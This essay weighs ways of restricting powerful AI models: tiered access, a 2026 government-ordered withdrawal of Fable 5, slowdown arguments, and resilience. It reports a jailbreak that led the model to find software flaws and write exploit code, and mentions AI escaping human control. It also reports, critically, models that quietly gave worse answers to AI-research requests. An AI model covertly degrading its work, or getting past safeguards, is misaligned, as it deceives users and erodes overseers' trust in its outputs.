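Scientists without approval can miss out on considerable benefits. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that attach to 12 chosen targets, a common first step in drug development, and outside laboratories found that nearly half of the designs worked. The company puts the usual rate at 10 to 15 percent. At those rates, a laboratory that needs five working designs would have to test about 10 with the model's help, instead of 33 to 50.

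At launch, Mythos 5.1 was open only to a set of American organisations, and Anthropic was working with the US government to admit others. Until they were admitted, even trustworthy organisations elsewhere, such as a drug company in Denmark or a university in Kenya, had to use a weaker model. Tiered access also protects least against qualified insiders. The scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, for example, would probably have passed any credential check.

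### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to switch off both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

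The government did not describe its concern in detail in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. DIGIT reports that researchers at Amazon had found the method, and that with it, Fable 5 identified software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that other models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws.

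The Commerce Department lifted the controls, and Fable 5 began to return on 1 July, as Stanciuc reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 after an approval on 26 June, but most of its other users were still waiting.

Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, so they lost the difference between Fable 5 and the next best model for 19 days, plus whatever the sudden stop disrupted. The benefit of the withdrawal is harder to judge. If other models could find the same flaws, it did little to protect anyone from this method. But Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and the government may have known of a more serious use.

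The government's order was poorly matched to the danger. As written, it would have cut off a Canadian hospital's security team while letting an American criminal keep using Fable 5. Anthropic's eventual fix was much narrower. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocked the method in more than 99 percent of cases. Montti (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*, warned that the classifier might also block harmless requests.

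A short, broad stop can make sense while engineers build a narrow fix, especially if the flaw is serious and nobody knows how far it extends. The government could have made this stop much less damaging by telling Anthropic at the start what was needed to lift it.

### Early restriction when harm is irreversible

The case for accepting a large loss of benefits is strongest when a mistake could not be undone. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, starts from the possibility that AI systems far more capable than people could escape human control and kill or disempower everyone. He argues that if there are realistic cases in which only a slowdown would allow enough time to make such systems safe, then rejecting any slowdown amounts to saying "our plan is to die" in those cases.

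Restraint can be in each country's own interest if each trusts the other to hold back and takes the danger seriously. Carlsmith illustrates this in answer to the common objection that a country which holds back will lose to a rival. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country rushes and builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. You have a reason to rush if the rival does, but if the rival holds back, rushing raises the chance of extinction from 10 to 50 percent, which few governments would want.

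Carlsmith admits that the second condition may fail, since a government that thinks the risk is imaginary will rush ahead regardless of what its rival does. Winter and Bullock similarly doubt that restrictions in democracies would lower the overall risk if research continued in authoritarian states. They add that powerful AI might prevent another catastrophe, such as a pandemic, so delaying it also carries some risk.

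These positions are closer in practice than they sound. Carlsmith emphasizes "building the brakes", which means gaining the ability to slow AI development if the evidence warrants it. Winter and Bullock also want governments to be able to act quickly. They mainly disagree about how much evidence a government should wait for, which depends on whether the evidence would arrive while a slowdown could still help.

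### Guarding the physical steps and preparing for failure

Another approach leaves AI models general and restricts access to the physical things an attacker needs. For biological weapons, these are synthetic DNA, certain equipment and dangerous samples. The main advantage of this approach is that it works whichever model the attacker used, including one with downloadable weights and no safeguards. It burdens people who order sensitive material, but not the millions who ask AI models about their blood tests.

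This approach depends on the physical steps staying hard to avoid. DNA sellers that don't screen and laboratory machines that print DNA already weaken it. It also offers little protection against cyberattacks, where an attacker may need only a computer and an internet connection.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues for *resilience*, which means limiting the damage when prevention fails, in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*. Once one company has built an AI ability, the cost of reproducing it falls quickly, so keeping it from everyone else takes increasingly intrusive controls. She would use the months before an ability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare for when anyone can have it.

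In *AI as Normal Technology*, also from 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, arguing that a model often lacks the context to recognise misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't detect whether the user will send it to willing customers or to the targets of a fraud. An email provider that sees the message arrive in thousands of inboxes has a better chance of recognising the fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences near the point of attack. They also warn that limiting powerful AI to a few organisations would make society more fragile, because everyone would depend on those few.

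Resilience measures such as better air filtration and faster vaccines reduce the harm from any successful biological attack, including one by a route that no regulator has thought of. They would also save lives in natural epidemics, so the money would not be wasted if no attack came.

Resilience requires an adaptation buffer long enough to build defences, and the few months by which open models trail closed ones are too short for most biological defences. Some harms would also leave society with little ability to recover. Nobody has a plan for protecting forests from mirror bacteria, and a society that had permanently lost control of its AI systems could not learn from the experience. Resilience is a strong alternative to restricting general AI skills when the worst outcome is a recoverable attack, but a much weaker one otherwise.

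### Who gets to refuse

Licences, bans and access tiers all give somebody the power to refuse permission. Carlsmith supports restraint, but one of his main worries is that international controls on AI would concentrate power in whoever runs them. This danger grows with the usefulness of the technology being controlled. Inspectors can keep track of uranium without watching the people who use the electricity it produces, but AI chips can do almost any kind of computing, so officials may have to look into a chip owner's business to find out whether the chip is being used for forbidden work.

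Companies, like governments, can misuse this power. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its new models would detect requests for help with developing leading language models and quietly give less effective answers. This restricted a precursor, since AI that speeds up AI research could bring other dangerous abilities closer. The company estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic and fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

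That spillover is tiny by volume, but it fell on people who build or study models that may compete with Anthropic's, and they would not have known that the answers were worse. Willison objected to a model that corrupted its replies to slow down research that might conflict with its maker's goals. Researchers protested, and Willison noted that a day later Anthropic apologised and promised to make the restriction visible, but did not promise to remove it.

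Leaving AI unrestricted would not guarantee that power stays spread out, because a few companies own most of the computing power needed to run the best models at scale. The details of a restriction matter as much as whether there is one. The researchers could object to Anthropic's policy because the company had described it in a public document. Customers who lost access to Fable 5 in the same week had much less basis for an objection, because the government had not explained its concern in its letter, even to Anthropic. If the law required such orders to state their reasons and expire on a fixed date, a government could still act in an emergency, and the people it cut off could contest the decision.
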